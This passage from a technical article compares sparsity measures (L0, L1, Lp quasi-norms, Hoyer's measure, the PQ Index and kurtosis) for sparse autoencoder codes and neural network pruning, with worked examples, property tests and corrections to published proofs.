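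He and colleagues also point to a theoretical problem with counting negligible entries. Theorems in compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from few measurements, guarantee recovery under conditions that get stricter as the number of non-zero entries grows. Counting negligible entries therefore increases the number of measurements needed for the guarantee, even though the meaningful part of the signal is the same. The researchers instead propose an effective count based on entropy.

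The second objection is that L0's gradient doesn't indicate how to make a code sparser. Lowering an active entry from 3 to 2.9, or even to 0.1, doesn't change L0. The gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so gradient-based training can't use an L0 penalty on its own to adjust the weights.

Without a gradient, the only general way to find the sparsest solution is to search through possible sets of active entries. This soon becomes infeasible, because there are about 10^176 ways to choose 50 latents from 64,000. Researchers have therefore often minimized other functions instead of L0, most commonly L1.

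### Encoders that produce exact zeros

The noise objection is much weaker for sparse autoencoder codes, because the encoder sets most entries to exactly zero. TopK does this, as do ReLU, which the basic encoder uses to zero negative values, and JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a positive threshold. A latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

Even with ReLU, L0 can count a latent as active when its concept is absent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a latent whose encoder value is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. If the two values are 3 and 0.2, ReLU passes both, and L0 counts the latent in both cases. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.2 removes the false activation but also reduces the true one to 2.8. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 3 and 0.

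L0 can therefore be unstable for ReLU codes even though their zeros are exact. Anthropic researchers warned about this in an April 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site. For their ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, training for twice as long with half as many latents sometimes changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. We would expect such a drop if many of the active latents were very weak.

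L0's lack of a useful gradient matters only for training, because measuring a finished code doesn't require a gradient. TopK avoids the problem because its training loss contains only the reconstruction error. JumpReLU autoencoders train on L0 directly by using its average over many inputs. Raising a latent's threshold slightly almost never changes L0 for a single input, but over many inputs, some encoder values lie just above the old threshold and drop out, so the average L0 falls smoothly.

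Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of the average loss with respect to a latent's threshold θ:

(R − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of encoder values at the threshold, λ is the weight of L0 in the loss, and R is the average increase in squared error when an activation right at the threshold is lost. Each active latent therefore adds a penalty of λ. Training raises the threshold when activations right at it reduce the error by less than λ on average, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more. The estimate uses only values in a narrow window around θ, which was 0.001 wide in the experiments, with activations rescaled to have a mean square of 1.

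Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a different penalty for JumpReLU codes. It multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's decoder direction, then by 4, and applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. With a direction of length 1, an activation of 1 adds 0.999 to the penalty and an activation of 0.05 adds 0.20. The sum over latents is close to L0 when the activations are large, but it has a usable gradient for small ones. Unlike L0, it doesn't satisfy scaling, since doubling all the activations raises the penalty.

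Researchers can now choose L0 in advance, though this is easier with some designs than others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) says a major drawback of JumpReLU is that reaching a particular L0 takes extensive tuning of the penalty weight λ. The original JumpReLU evaluation used the trained autoencoders with L0 closest to each target, so it directly compared some with significantly different L0 values. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial data, adjusts the penalty automatically during training until L0 reaches its target.

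The target L0 affects what the latents represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations from five features, with two active on average, and started an autoencoder at the correct dictionary. With L0 set to 1.8, training moved it away from that dictionary and mixed correlated features. With L0 set to 2, an autoencoder recovered the features. In their 50-feature experiment, an L0 of 18, above the correct 11, also produced some mixed latents, although many others were still correct. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. A rule that prefers sparser codes can therefore favor an autoencoder with mixed latents. But because L0 is a count, it can be compared directly with the number of features that are actually active.

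### Rescaling a single latent

Another argument for L0 is that it doesn't depend on how a latent's scale is split between its activation and its decoder direction. A latent contributes its activation times its direction, so multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the direction by 10 leaves the contribution the same. In the toy code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0), latent 2 has the direction (1, 0, 0). Dividing its activation by 3 and multiplying its direction by 3 gives the code (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the direction (3, 0, 0). The reconstruction is still (3, 0.6, 0.8), and L0 is still 2.

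We can make this change for every input at once in a ReLU encoder by multiplying the latent's encoder weights and bias by the constant. In a JumpReLU encoder, we must also multiply the threshold, because otherwise the latent would switch on for different inputs. With TopK, we must rescale after the selection, since rescaling before it could change which latents are the k largest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that such changes can make activations, and therefore the L1 norm, as small as we like without affecting the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

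It seems reasonable to require a sparsity measure to give the same score before and after such a change, because the two autoencoders turn every activation into the same sum of contributions. This requirement is much stronger than scaling, which covers only multiplying every entry by the same constant, and very few measures satisfy it.

Take any code with k non-zero entries out of N, and divide each non-zero entry by its own value. The result has k ones and N − k zeros. Each division rescales a single latent, so S has not changed. If S also ignores the order of the entries, we can move the ones to the front:

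S(c) = S([1, …, 1, 0, …, 0]), with k ones and N − k zeros

The right-hand side depends only on k and N. Every measure that meets the requirement is therefore some function of L0 and the width.

A measure S that depends only on L0 and the vector length N can't satisfy Robin Hood. Moving 1 from the larger entry of [1, 3] to the smaller gives [2, 2]. Both vectors have two non-zero entries out of two, so S is the same for both, but Robin Hood requires it to fall. S also fails rising tide, because adding a positive constant to every entry of [1, 3, 5] leaves it unchanged when it should fall. It fails Bill Gates because enlarging a non-zero entry changes neither L0 nor N.

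The remaining properties are scaling, which follows from the requirement, and cloning and babies, which depend on how the formula uses N. Any such measure can therefore have at most three of the six properties, and the negated fraction has all three.

An example with two latents shows the conflict. If we take the code [1, 1], multiply the first activation by 10 and divide that latent's direction by 10, the code becomes [10, 1] and the reconstruction is unchanged. L0 stays at 2, but the Gini index, which has all six properties, rises from 0 to 0.41. Larger constants bring it arbitrarily close to 0.5, its maximum for two entries.

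The usual way around this is to fix the scale before measuring sparsity. Anthropic treats a latent's activation as its value in the code times the length of its decoder direction. To simplify analysis, it converts each trained autoencoder into one that makes identical predictions but has directions of length 1. In the example, if both directions originally had length 1, those for the code [10, 1] have lengths 0.1 and 1. The adjusted activations are then [1, 1] again, and the Gini index is 0 before and after the rescaling. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the score now depends on the decoder as well as the code.

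With directions of length 1, each entry of the code equals the length of that latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Another sensible scale divides each activation by the latent's usual value when it is active, which measures how strongly a concept is present compared with other inputs. Suppose that, with unit directions, one latent's usual value is about 10 and another's is about 1. On an input where both have their usual values, the code is [10, 1] on the first scale, with a Gini index of 0.41, and [1, 1] on the second, with a Gini index of 0. The Gini index therefore depends on which scale we choose, even though both remove the effect of arbitrary rescaling, while L0 is 2 on either one.

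## L1 and the Lp quasi-norms

Researchers who need a gradient usually replace L0 with a sum over the entries. The simplest choice is the L1 norm, which for non-negative entries is just their total:

L1(c) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

The Lp family raises each entry to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding, and reverses the power afterwards:

Lp(c) = (c₁^p + c₂^p + … + c_N^p)^(1/p)

To compute Lp at p = 0.5, we add up the square roots of the entries and square the result. The code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) has an L1 of 4 and an Lp of about 7.5 at p = 0.5.

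For p below 1, Lp isn't a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality, which says that the norm of a sum of two vectors can't exceed the sum of their norms. At p = 0.5, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an Lp of 1, but their sum, (1, 1), has an Lp of 4. A quasi-norm only has to satisfy a weaker version, in which the norm of the sum is at most some constant times the sum of the norms. For Lp the smallest constant that works is 2^(1/p − 1). At p = 0.5 this is 2, which is the ratio in the example, where the Lp of the sum is 4 and the sum of the Lp values is 2.

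As p approaches 0, c^p approaches 1 for every positive entry c and stays at 0 when c is 0, so the sum of the powers approaches L0. At small p the sum therefore behaves much like a count of the nonzero entries, and the choice of p can decide which of two codes counts as sparser. The earlier codes u = (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and v = (17, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) both have an L1 of 20. At p = 0.5 the sum is 8.9 for u and 8.4 for v, so v is sparser. At p = 0.2 it is 5.5 for u and 7.0 for v, so u is sparser.

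### Results on the six properties

Both measures grow as a vector gets less sparse, so we negate them to get S. The values below use p = 0.5 for Lp.

| Test pair | S should | −L1 | −Lp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | fall | −9 → −9 (fails) | −24.7 → −26.5 |
| Scaling | stay the same | −9 → −18 (fails) | −24.7 → −49.4 (fails) |
| Rising tide | fall | −9 → −10.5 | −24.7 → −29.6 |
| Cloning | stay the same | −9 → −18 (fails) | −24.7 → −98.7 (fails) |
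| Bill Gates | rise | −9 → −24 (fails) | −24.7 → −51.9 (fails) |
| Babies | rise | −9 → −9 (fails) | −24.7 → −24.7 (fails) |

L1 can't tell [0, 1, 3, 5] from [0, 2, 3, 4], because a transfer never changes the total. Lp can, and Hurley and Rickard prove with a derivative that it always does. Suppose we move α from a larger entry cᵢ to a smaller entry cⱼ. Only two terms in the sum of powers change, and together they equal

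f(α) = (cᵢ − α)^p + (cⱼ + α)^p

The derivative with respect to α is

f′(α) = p × [(cⱼ + α)^(p−1) − (cᵢ − α)^(p−1)]

Since p − 1 is negative, the smaller of the two entries has the larger (p − 1)th power. The receiving entry stays smaller until α reaches half the gap, so f′ is positive up to that point. The sum of powers therefore rises throughout the transfer, and S falls, as the Robin Hood property requires.

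In the same formula, both powers equal 1 at p = 1, so the derivative is zero and the transfer does not change the L1 norm. Above p = 1, the derivative changes sign. At p = 2, for example, the transfer from [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 2, 3, 4] lowers the sum of squares from 35 to 29, so a negated sum of squares would score the more even vector as sparser.

Both measures satisfy rising tide, but only because adding a constant makes every entry bigger. Adding 1 to each entry of [2, 2] lowers −L1 from −4 to −6, although [3, 3] is as even as [2, 2]. Hurley and Rickard's proof for Lp contains a reversed inequality. They claim that the sum of the (cᵢ + α)^p exceeds the sum of the cᵢ^p plus Nα^p, but for [1, 3, 5] with α = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the first is 5.4 and the second is 7.1. The conclusion still holds because each (cᵢ + α)^p is larger than cᵢ^p.

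−L1 and −Lp fail Scaling and Bill Gates because L1 and Lp measure size as well as spread. Multiplying a vector by 10 multiplies both by 10. Enlarging any entry, however large it already is, raises both, so S falls when Bill Gates requires it to rise. As a result, −L1 ranks (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which scores −3, as sparser than (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0), which scores −4. At p = 0.5, −Lp ranks this pair correctly, with scores of −9 and −7.5. But halving the first code to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) raises its score to −4.5, and −Lp then ranks the pair incorrectly too.

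The failures on cloning and babies are easier to repair. The averaged version of L1 in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* satisfies both cloning and babies. For example, adding two zeros to [0, 1, 3, 5] lowers the average from 2.25 to 1.5. Averaging the powers in Lp likewise gives a measure that satisfies Robin Hood, rising tide, cloning and babies. The pq-mean divides one such average by another, which adds scaling and with it Bill Gates.

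### Why minimizing L1 works

L1 is a poor score for sparsity, but it has long been used as a penalty. A penalty is a term in a loss, so it only has to push the solution in a useful direction while another term or a constraint limits how far it moves. A score has to be comparable across finished codes, which may come from different inputs, dictionaries or models.

Much of that record comes from compressed sensing. Suppose we want to recover a sparse vector w, and our only measurement is w₁ + 2w₂ = 4. Minimizing the sum of squares gives (0.8, 1.6), which has no zeros, while minimizing L1 gives (0, 2). Along the line of solutions, L1 changes at a constant rate until an entry crosses zero, so its minimum is at a point where an entry is zero.

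L1 is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and linear programming can find one efficiently. Hurley and Rickard note that in most settings the L1 solution shows which entries of the L0 solution are non-zero, and that finding them otherwise would take an exhaustive search.

Pastor and colleagues offer a further justification for L1, claiming that under linear constraints, minimizing L1 is equivalent to minimizing L1 divided by the largest entry. That ratio is scale-free, so L1 would also act as a scale-free measure under those constraints.

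The equivalence is false in general. Under the constraints w₁ = w₂ and 5w₁ + w₃ = 5, minimizing L1 gives (1, 1, 0), which has an L1 of 2, compared with 5 for (0, 0, 5). Minimizing the ratio instead gives (0, 0, 5), where the ratio is 1, its lowest possible value, compared with 2 for (1, 1, 0). The solution (0, 0, 5) is also sparser by L0. The proof fails because it divides each candidate by its largest entry and later drops that factor from the quantity to minimize, although the factor differs between candidates.

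The constraints rule out plain rescaling. For example, halving (0, 2) gives (0, 1), which no longer satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 4. So although L1 fails the scaling property, shrinking the whole vector can't produce a fake improvement here.

When L1 is used as a score, it depends on the scale of the activations. If one activation vector is twice another, the same latents with doubled values reconstruct it, and L1 doubles. The codes of a model with larger activations would therefore score as less sparse, even if their pattern were identical.

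### The scaling loophole in autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty minimizes the reconstruction error plus the L1 of the code times a penalty weight λ. The constraints no longer protect against the rescaling described earlier, because training adjusts the decoder as well as the code. Training can therefore lower L1 by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions.

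*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) shows that shrinking the code also defeats any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero. Making p smaller doesn't help, because Lp shrinks with the code just as L1 does and can approach zero while the code stays dense.

The remedy is to limit the decoder weights. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) recommended giving them unit norm, and Lu and colleagues describe adding a second penalty on their squared size. Anthropic's approach of multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction also works. TopK needs no such limit, because shrinking the activations doesn't change how many of them are non-zero. A scale-free penalty, such as one based on Hoyer's ratio, doesn't need one either, because shrinking all the activations equally leaves the penalty unchanged.

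### Shrinkage at a fixed decoder length

Fixing the lengths of the directions closes the loophole, but the penalty still pulls activations below their best values. Researchers call this shrinkage. With one latent, the calculation is short. Let a be the activation that would reconstruct the input best, and let h be the activation that the autoencoder uses. With a direction of length 1, the part of the loss that depends on h is

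½(a − h)² + λh

The minimum is at h = a − λ, or at zero if a is smaller than λ, so subtracting λ both removes weak activations and shrinks strong ones.

In the running example, the activation (3.1, 0.6, 0.7) has best values of 3.1 for latent 2 and 0.92 for latent 5, whose directions are at right angles. With λ = 0.5 and the other latents at zero, these values become 2.6 and 0.42. Both shrink by 0.5, which is 16% of the larger value and 54% of the smaller.

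Shrinkage therefore changes the spread of a code as well as its size. In the example, the share of the larger entry rises from 77% to 86%, and the effective count falls from 1.55 to 1.31. A scale-free score corrects only for the change in size, so an L1-trained autoencoder could score as sparser partly because the penalty has distorted its activations.

### Measuring shrinkage

The most direct test of whether the L1 penalty has pushed activations down is to re-fit them and see whether they rise. Gao and colleagues ran the encoder and recorded which latents were active. Keeping that set and the decoder fixed, they then searched for the non-negative activations that gave the lowest squared error. The re-fitted activations tended to be higher in ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, while in TopK autoencoders the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction.

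Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. At an L0 of about 4, re-fitting raised the activations of the L1 autoencoder's active latents by 22.5% on average and cut its squared error by 91.2%. The TopK activations changed by −0.05% on average, but the error still fell by 64.8%, so the TopK encoder was also imprecise but didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate activations. Bal notes that shrinkage matters when ranking latents by activation strength or raising an alarm when one exceeds a threshold.

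Other measurements of shrinkage use the reconstruction instead of the code. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) multiplies all reconstructions by the single factor that minimizes the squared error, and calls the inverse of that factor γ. An unbiased autoencoder has a γ of 1, and shrinkage lowers it. For the L1 autoencoders, γ fell further below 1 as λ increased.

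Comparing only the lengths of inputs and reconstructions would exaggerate shrinkage. Even without shrinkage, an imperfect autoencoder's reconstructions are too short on average, because they lack the part of the input that it failed to capture. If that part accounts for 24% of the mean squared length, the typical reconstruction is about 13% shorter than its input, even with γ equal to 1.

This caution applies to a more recent measurement by Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026). In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained autoencoders of width 4,096 on Pythia 70M, a small language model, with all decoder directions at length 1. The L1 autoencoder lost up to about 25% of the magnitude at an L0 of about 22. They attribute this to overlap between the directions, because suppressing latents that respond to correlated noise takes a large λ, which also suppresses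 the right latents.

Their shrinkage ratio is the average L1 of the reconstructions divided by the average L1 of the original activations, so 1 means no loss of magnitude. The ratio doesn't separate shrinkage from ordinary reconstruction error. TopK, which has no L1 penalty, still scored 0.954 at an L0 of 128, so some of the 25% loss may also come from reconstruction error. The 25% figure isn't directly comparable with Bal's 22.5% either, because Bal's describes the latents, not the reconstructions.

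Chaudhry and colleagues also define an L1-to-L0 ratio, which divides the L1 of each code by its number of active latents and averages over inputs, but they report no values for it. The ratio is the mean size of an active latent, so shrinkage lowers it, from 2.01 to 1.51 in the running example. Extra weak latents also lower it. Adding a third activation of 0.1 to the original pair reduces the ratio to 1.37 without shrinking either of the first two. The ratio is most useful for comparing autoencoders with the same decoder lengths and similar active sets.

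### Training penalties after L1

In 2024, researchers tried several penalties that shrink strong activations less than L1 does. L1 has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it subtracts the same amount from every active latent. The square root has a slope of 0.25 at an activation of 4 and a slope of 5 at 0.01, so it removes weak activations while barely shrinking strong ones. The same decreasing slope lets Lp satisfy Robin Hood, because raising a small entry increases the penalty more than lowering a large one by the same amount reduces it.

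In a February 2024 Anthropic update, Adam Jermyn and colleagues proposed the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as a penalty. Its slope is 1 at zero and about 0.01 at an activation of 3. Hurley and Rickard had already included the sum of tanh((ac)^b) among their fifteen measures. They report that its negative satisfies Robin Hood and rising tide, the same two properties as Lp. The Robin Hood result holds for b up to 1 but not in general. With a = 1 and b = 2, the transfer from [0.1, 0.3] to [0.2, 0.2] lowers the sum from 0.100 to 0.080, so the negated sum S rises when it should fall.

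Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann proposed a square-root version of the L1 penalty in a 2024 LessWrong post. It adds up the square roots of the activations, which gives the sum inside Lp at p = 0.5. The slope of this penalty grows without limit near zero, so switching a latent on by a tiny amount always raises the penalty more than it lowers the reconstruction error. Zero is therefore a local minimum for every latent, including those that should be active.

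Annealing p is a way around this. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, began training with p = 1, kept it there for a while, and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. At p = 0.2 an activation of 1 costs 1 and an activation of 10 costs only 1.6, which is close to counting. Starting with a low p had left their early runs stuck in poor solutions. Because changing p also changes the size of the penalty, they adjusted λ at each step so that the total penalty on recent batches stayed the same:

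new λ = old λ × (sum of activations^old p) / (sum of activations^new p)

They tested the method on models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello, where they could check latents against known facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a particular square. Annealing consistently beat a constant L1 penalty and greatly reduced shrinkage. It also performed about as well as the gated design of April 2024, which needs 50% more computation per pass.

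The gated design keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the values that determine which latents are on. A separate set of values determines how strongly those latents activate. The gated design's reconstructions had a γ of about 1, which means they showed almost no shrinkage.

A penalty closer in shape to L0 doesn't guarantee a sparser result. Lu and colleagues compared L1 with a logarithmic penalty on activations from a Pythia model. The logarithmic penalty produced an average of 58.2 active latents, compared with 38.2 for L1, at nearly the same reconstruction error (45.1 and 46.2). They note that closer approximations to L0 are harder to optimize.

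TopK and JumpReLU, both from mid-2024, control the number of active latents more directly. In May 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues described these two and BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each input, as the state of the art in efficiency. Anthropic's 2025 penalty for JumpReLU codes still uses tanh.

Chaudhry and colleagues return to L1 in a modified form. To reduce both shrinkage and dead latents, they give each latent its own penalty weight, which is smaller when the latent's average activation is high, and add a small penalty on the squared activations. At an L0 of about 128 on Pythia 70M, their method had a shrinkage ratio of 0.876, below TopK's 0.954, but only 3.1% of its latents were dead, compared with 12.0% for TopK.

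On the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, at an L0 of about 32, their method left 55.4% of latents dead and explained 19.9% of the variance, while TopK left 88.0% dead but explained 50.5%. They ran TopK without the usual countermeasures against dead latents, so its share of dead latents is probably higher than it would be in normal use.

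## Hoyer's ratio and other ratios of norms

Dividing one norm by another gives a measure that satisfies scaling, which L1 and the Lp quasi-norms fail. The most common choice divides L1 by the L2 norm:

L2(c) = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_N²)

For the code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0), L1 is 4 and L2 is √10, so L1/L2 is 1.26. It is still 1.26 if we double every entry. The square of L1/L2 is the effective count used earlier.

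### Building Hoyer's measure

L1/L2 has a fixed range for vectors of a given length. Squaring L1 gives the sum of squares plus a product for each pair of entries. None of these products is negative, so L1 is at least as large as L2, and the two are equal only when a single entry is non-zero. The upper limit comes from the identity

N × L2² − L1² = N² × (variance of the entries)

Since a variance is never negative, L1/L2 is at most √N, and it reaches √N only when all the entries are equal.

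Hoyer introduced his measure in 2004, in a paper on non-negative matrix factorization, a method that splits data into additive parts. It reverses this range and stretches it to run from 0 to 1:

H(c) = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

For [0, 1, 3, 5], L1/L2 is 9/√35 = 1.52 and √N is 2, so H is 0.479.

An all-zero vector has no score, because H divides by the L2 norm, which is zero. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* points out that ratios in this family have no limit as a vector shrinks to zero, so no value we assign there would make the score continuous. For example, H is 0 for (ε, ε) and 1 for (ε, 0), for any ε > 0.

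### Hoyer's measure against the six properties

A Robin Hood transfer of α from cᵢ to cⱼ leaves L1 alone, so only the sum of squares matters. It changes by

(cᵢ − α)² + (cⱼ + α)² − cᵢ² − cⱼ² = −2α(cᵢ − cⱼ − α)

Since α is at most half the gap between the two entries, the bracket is positive and the sum of squares falls. L2 therefore falls, L1/L2 rises, and H falls, as it should. Changing [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 2, 3, 4] lowers the sum of squares by 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, from 35 to 29, and lowers H from 0.479 to 0.329.

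Hurley and Rickard prove the same thing with a derivative, but their preprint has a sign error. The derivative should contain the factor cⱼ − cᵢ + 2α, which is negative only while α is below half the gap between cᵢ and cⱼ. The preprint has −2α instead, which would make every transfer lower H, even one that only swaps the two entries.

H also satisfies scaling, so rising tide and Bill Gates follow by the earlier derivations. For Bill Gates, we can work out exactly when growth starts to help. Raising one entry raises H once that entry exceeds

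(sum of squares of the other entries) / (sum of the other entries)

Under Hoyer's ratio, raising the 1 in [0, 1, 3, 5] makes the vector less sparse until that entry reaches 34/8 = 4.25, which is the sum of the other entries' squares divided by the sum of those entries. Raising it further makes the vector sparser.

To check babies, it helps to rewrite the formula as

H(c) = 1 − (L1/L2 − 1) / (√N − 1)

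Appending a zero doesn't change L1/L2 but raises √N, so H rises. Hurley and Rickard mark this proof as obvious, but H doesn't rise for a vector with only one non-zero entry, which already scores the maximum of 1. For example, (5, 0) and (5, 0, 0) tie.

That leaves cloning, which H fails. Joining a vector to a copy of itself multiplies both L1/L2 and √N by √2, but the 1 in the denominator stays a 1. With M copies in total, the score becomes

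(√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1/√M)

H is 0.479 for [0, 1, 3, 5], 0.370 for two copies and 0.319 for four, and it approaches 0.239 as the number of copies M grows. The drop is large because the vector is short. For a code of width 16,000, cloning once lowers H by only about 0.2%.

### The error on rising tide

In the preprint's table, Hoyer's measure satisfies rising tide but L2/L1 does not, although the two measures rank vectors with the same number of entries in the same order. The result for L2/L1 is wrong because of a mistake in the algebra.

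Write s₁ for the sum of the entries and s₂ for the sum of their squares. Adding α to every entry turns s₁ into s₁ + Nα, and s₂ into s₂ + 2αs₁ + Nα². Rising tide requires L2/L1 to fall. Squaring both sides, cross-multiplying and cancelling the common terms reduces this requirement to

(N·s₂ − s₁²)(2s₁ + Nα) > 0

The second bracket is positive. The first is N² times the variance, so it is also positive unless all the entries are equal, and the definition of rising tide excludes that case. L2/L1 therefore satisfies rising tide.

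Hurley and Rickard start from the same inequality, but when rearranging it they put the factor N on s₁² instead of on s₂. Their result requires α to be less than a negative number, which is −0.037 for [1, 3, 5]. No positive α meets this condition, so L2/L1 would fail rising tide on every vector, which their own test pair disproves. The correct condition is α > −2s₁/N, or α > −6 for [1, 3, 5]. Their proof for Hoyer's measure, a few pages later, uses the right inequality, N·s₂ > s₁².

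In the corrected row, L2/L1 satisfies four properties: Robin Hood, scaling, rising tide and Bill Gates. With Hoyer's normalization, it also satisfies the babies property, apart from the tie just mentioned.

### Replacing the normalization

Hurley and Rickard remark that normalizing a measure to gain one property generally breaks another, and they name Hoyer's measure as the exception. A slightly different normalization does better still. The only thing that stops H from satisfying cloning is the 1 in its denominator, so we can drop it:

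(√N − L1/L2) / √N = 1 − L1/(√N × L2)

This is the value that H approached under repeated cloning. It gives 0.239 for [0, 1, 3, 5] and 0.239 for its clone.

The general version uses two exponents, p and q:

I(c) = 1 − N^(1/q − 1/p) × Lp(c)/Lq(c)

Diao, Wang and colleagues call this the PQ Index in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023). It equals 1 plus the pq-mean described earlier, so both measures rank vectors in the same order for the same p and q. The power of N turns the sums inside the norms into averages, which cloning doesn't change.

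The Robin Hood property determines which exponents we can use. As the derivative for Lp showed, a transfer raises the sum of pth powers when p is below 1, leaves it unchanged at p = 1 and lowers it when p is above 1. If p ≤ 1 ≤ q and p ≠ q, a transfer cannot lower the p-norm or raise the q-norm, and it changes at least one of them, so the index falls. Diao and colleagues also prove that if both exponents are below 1, or both above it, some transfer in some vector raises the index.

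The test pairs give the following results, with p = 1 and q = 2 for the PQ Index.

| Test pair | S should | L2/L1 | Hoyer | PQ Index | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | fall | 0.657 → 0.598 | 0.479 → 0.329 | 0.239 → 0.164 | 0.577 → 0.420 |
| Scaling | stay the same | 0.657 → 0.657 | 0.479 → 0.479 | 0.239 → 0.239 | 0.577 → 0.577 |
| Rising tide | fall | 0.657 → 0.637 | 0.288 → 0.222 | 0.122 → 0.094 | 0.577 → 0.534 |
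| Cloning | stay the same | 0.657 → 0.465 (fails) | 0.479 → 0.370 (fails) | 0.239 → 0.239 | 0.577 → 0.289 (fails) |
| Bill Gates | rise | 0.657 → 0.844 | 0.479 → 0.815 | 0.239 → 0.407 | 0.577 → 0.952 |
| Babies | rise | 0.657 → 0.657 (fails) | 0.479 → 0.640 | 0.239 → 0.379 | 0.577 → 0.577 (fails) |

The drawback of the new normalization is that the maximum score depends on the number of entries, N. With p = 1 and q = 2, a vector with one non-zero entry scores 1 − 1/√N, which is 0.5 for four entries and 0.992 for 16,000. Any measure that strictly satisfies the babies property depends on length in this way, because it must score (5, 0, 0) higher than (5, 0).

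The index also has a geometric meaning at p = 1 and q = 2. In *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) rescale a vector to length 1 and measure its distance from the vector of length 1 with equal entries, which is √(2I), or 0.69 for [0, 1, 3, 5]. They also prove that this version of the index never exceeds the Gini index.

Diao and colleagues built the index to decide how many weights to remove from a neural network in each round of pruning. They wanted it to satisfy cloning because the number of weights changes between rounds, much as width changes between dictionaries. In its simplest form, with p = 1 and q = 2, their rule keeps N × (1 − I)² weights, which equals (L1/L2)². On a small image classifier, about 10 rounds of this rule gave similar accuracy to about 25 rounds of removing a fixed 20%. With p = 0.5 and q = 1, the rule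 pruned more cautiously. They say the joint effect of p and q has not yet been thoroughly analyzed. This matters because the choice of p can reverse a ranking, as it did for the codes u and v.

### A family with a disputed origin

In their introduction, Diao and colleagues describe the PQ Index as the first norm-based measure, to their knowledge, with all six properties. Later in the paper, they credit a 2005 paper by Alexander Bronstein and colleagues with a similar formula, for p ≤ 1 and q = 2, and the 2009 journal paper by Hurley and Rickard with a proof for p ≤ 1 < q. By their own account, then, the measure wasn't new, but their proof that other exponents fail and the application to pruning seem to be new.

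The earlier history is also unclear. Hurley and Rickard cite the paper by Bronstein and colleagues as the source of the pq-mean, although reviewers suggested the measure to them. That paper is about separating transmitted images from reflected ones. According to *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, it suggests that dividing Lp by L2 "may turn out to be the best sparseness criterion" but leaves the idea for later study. Pastor and colleagues conclude that the pq-means have "no clear origin" and no formal derivation, and they set out to supply the derivation. Their argument relies on the false claim about mixtures discussed earlier.

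Pastor and colleagues also extend the family to q = ∞, where the largest entry replaces Lq. The resulting measure, −L1/(N × largest entry), fails Robin Hood, although they report that it passes all their tests. It fails because a transfer between two smaller entries changes neither the total nor the largest entry. For example, [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 1.5, 2.5, 5] both score −0.45.

### Why kurtosis fails Robin Hood

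Kurtosis is also a ratio of norms, since it equals (L4/L2)⁴. Both exponents are above 1, so Diao and colleagues' theorem rules it out. It passes Robin Hood in the table only because the transfer tested there involves the largest entry.

The earlier counterexample from Hurley and Rickard, [0.3, 1, 2] against [0.31, 0.99, 2], involves the two smaller entries. The 2 contributes 16 of the 17.0 in the sum of fourth powers, so the transfer lowers that sum by only 0.2%. It lowers the squared sum of squares by 0.5%. The denominator shrinks faster than the numerator, so kurtosis rises. In general, a small transfer between entries a and b raises kurtosis whenever

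a² + ab + b² < (sum of fourth powers) / (sum of squares)

Here the left side is 1.39 and the right side is 3.34. In a code with one dominant latent, making the weak latents more equal would therefore increase kurtosis, and so the measured sparsity.

Pastor and colleagues multiply kurtosis by N, which makes it satisfy cloning and babies as well. It then fails only Robin Hood, the property that most directly expresses what concentration means.

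Hurley and Rickard also found a practical problem with kurtosis. When they drew vectors of zeros and ones and gradually raised the probability of a zero, kurtosis barely moved until the vectors were almost as sparse as possible, then rose sharply. This happens because a vector with k equal nonzero entries, with the rest zero, has a kurtosis of 1/k. In a vector of 100 entries, going from 100 ones to 10 raises kurtosis only from 0.01 to 0.1, but raises Hoyer's measure from 0 to 0.76. Hurley and Rickard warn that this makes kurtosis awkward to optimize, since it shows little progress until the vector is very sparse.

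### Hoyer density as a training penalty

Bilinear autoencoders use Hoyer's measure for training. In these autoencoders, a basic latent multiplies two weighted sums of the model's activation, so its value is a quadratic function of the activation and can be negative. There is no threshold to set small values to exactly zero, so L0 would count nearly every latent as active, and any sparsity has to come from a penalty. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, add the Hoyer density of each latent to the reconstruction error, multiplied by a weight α:

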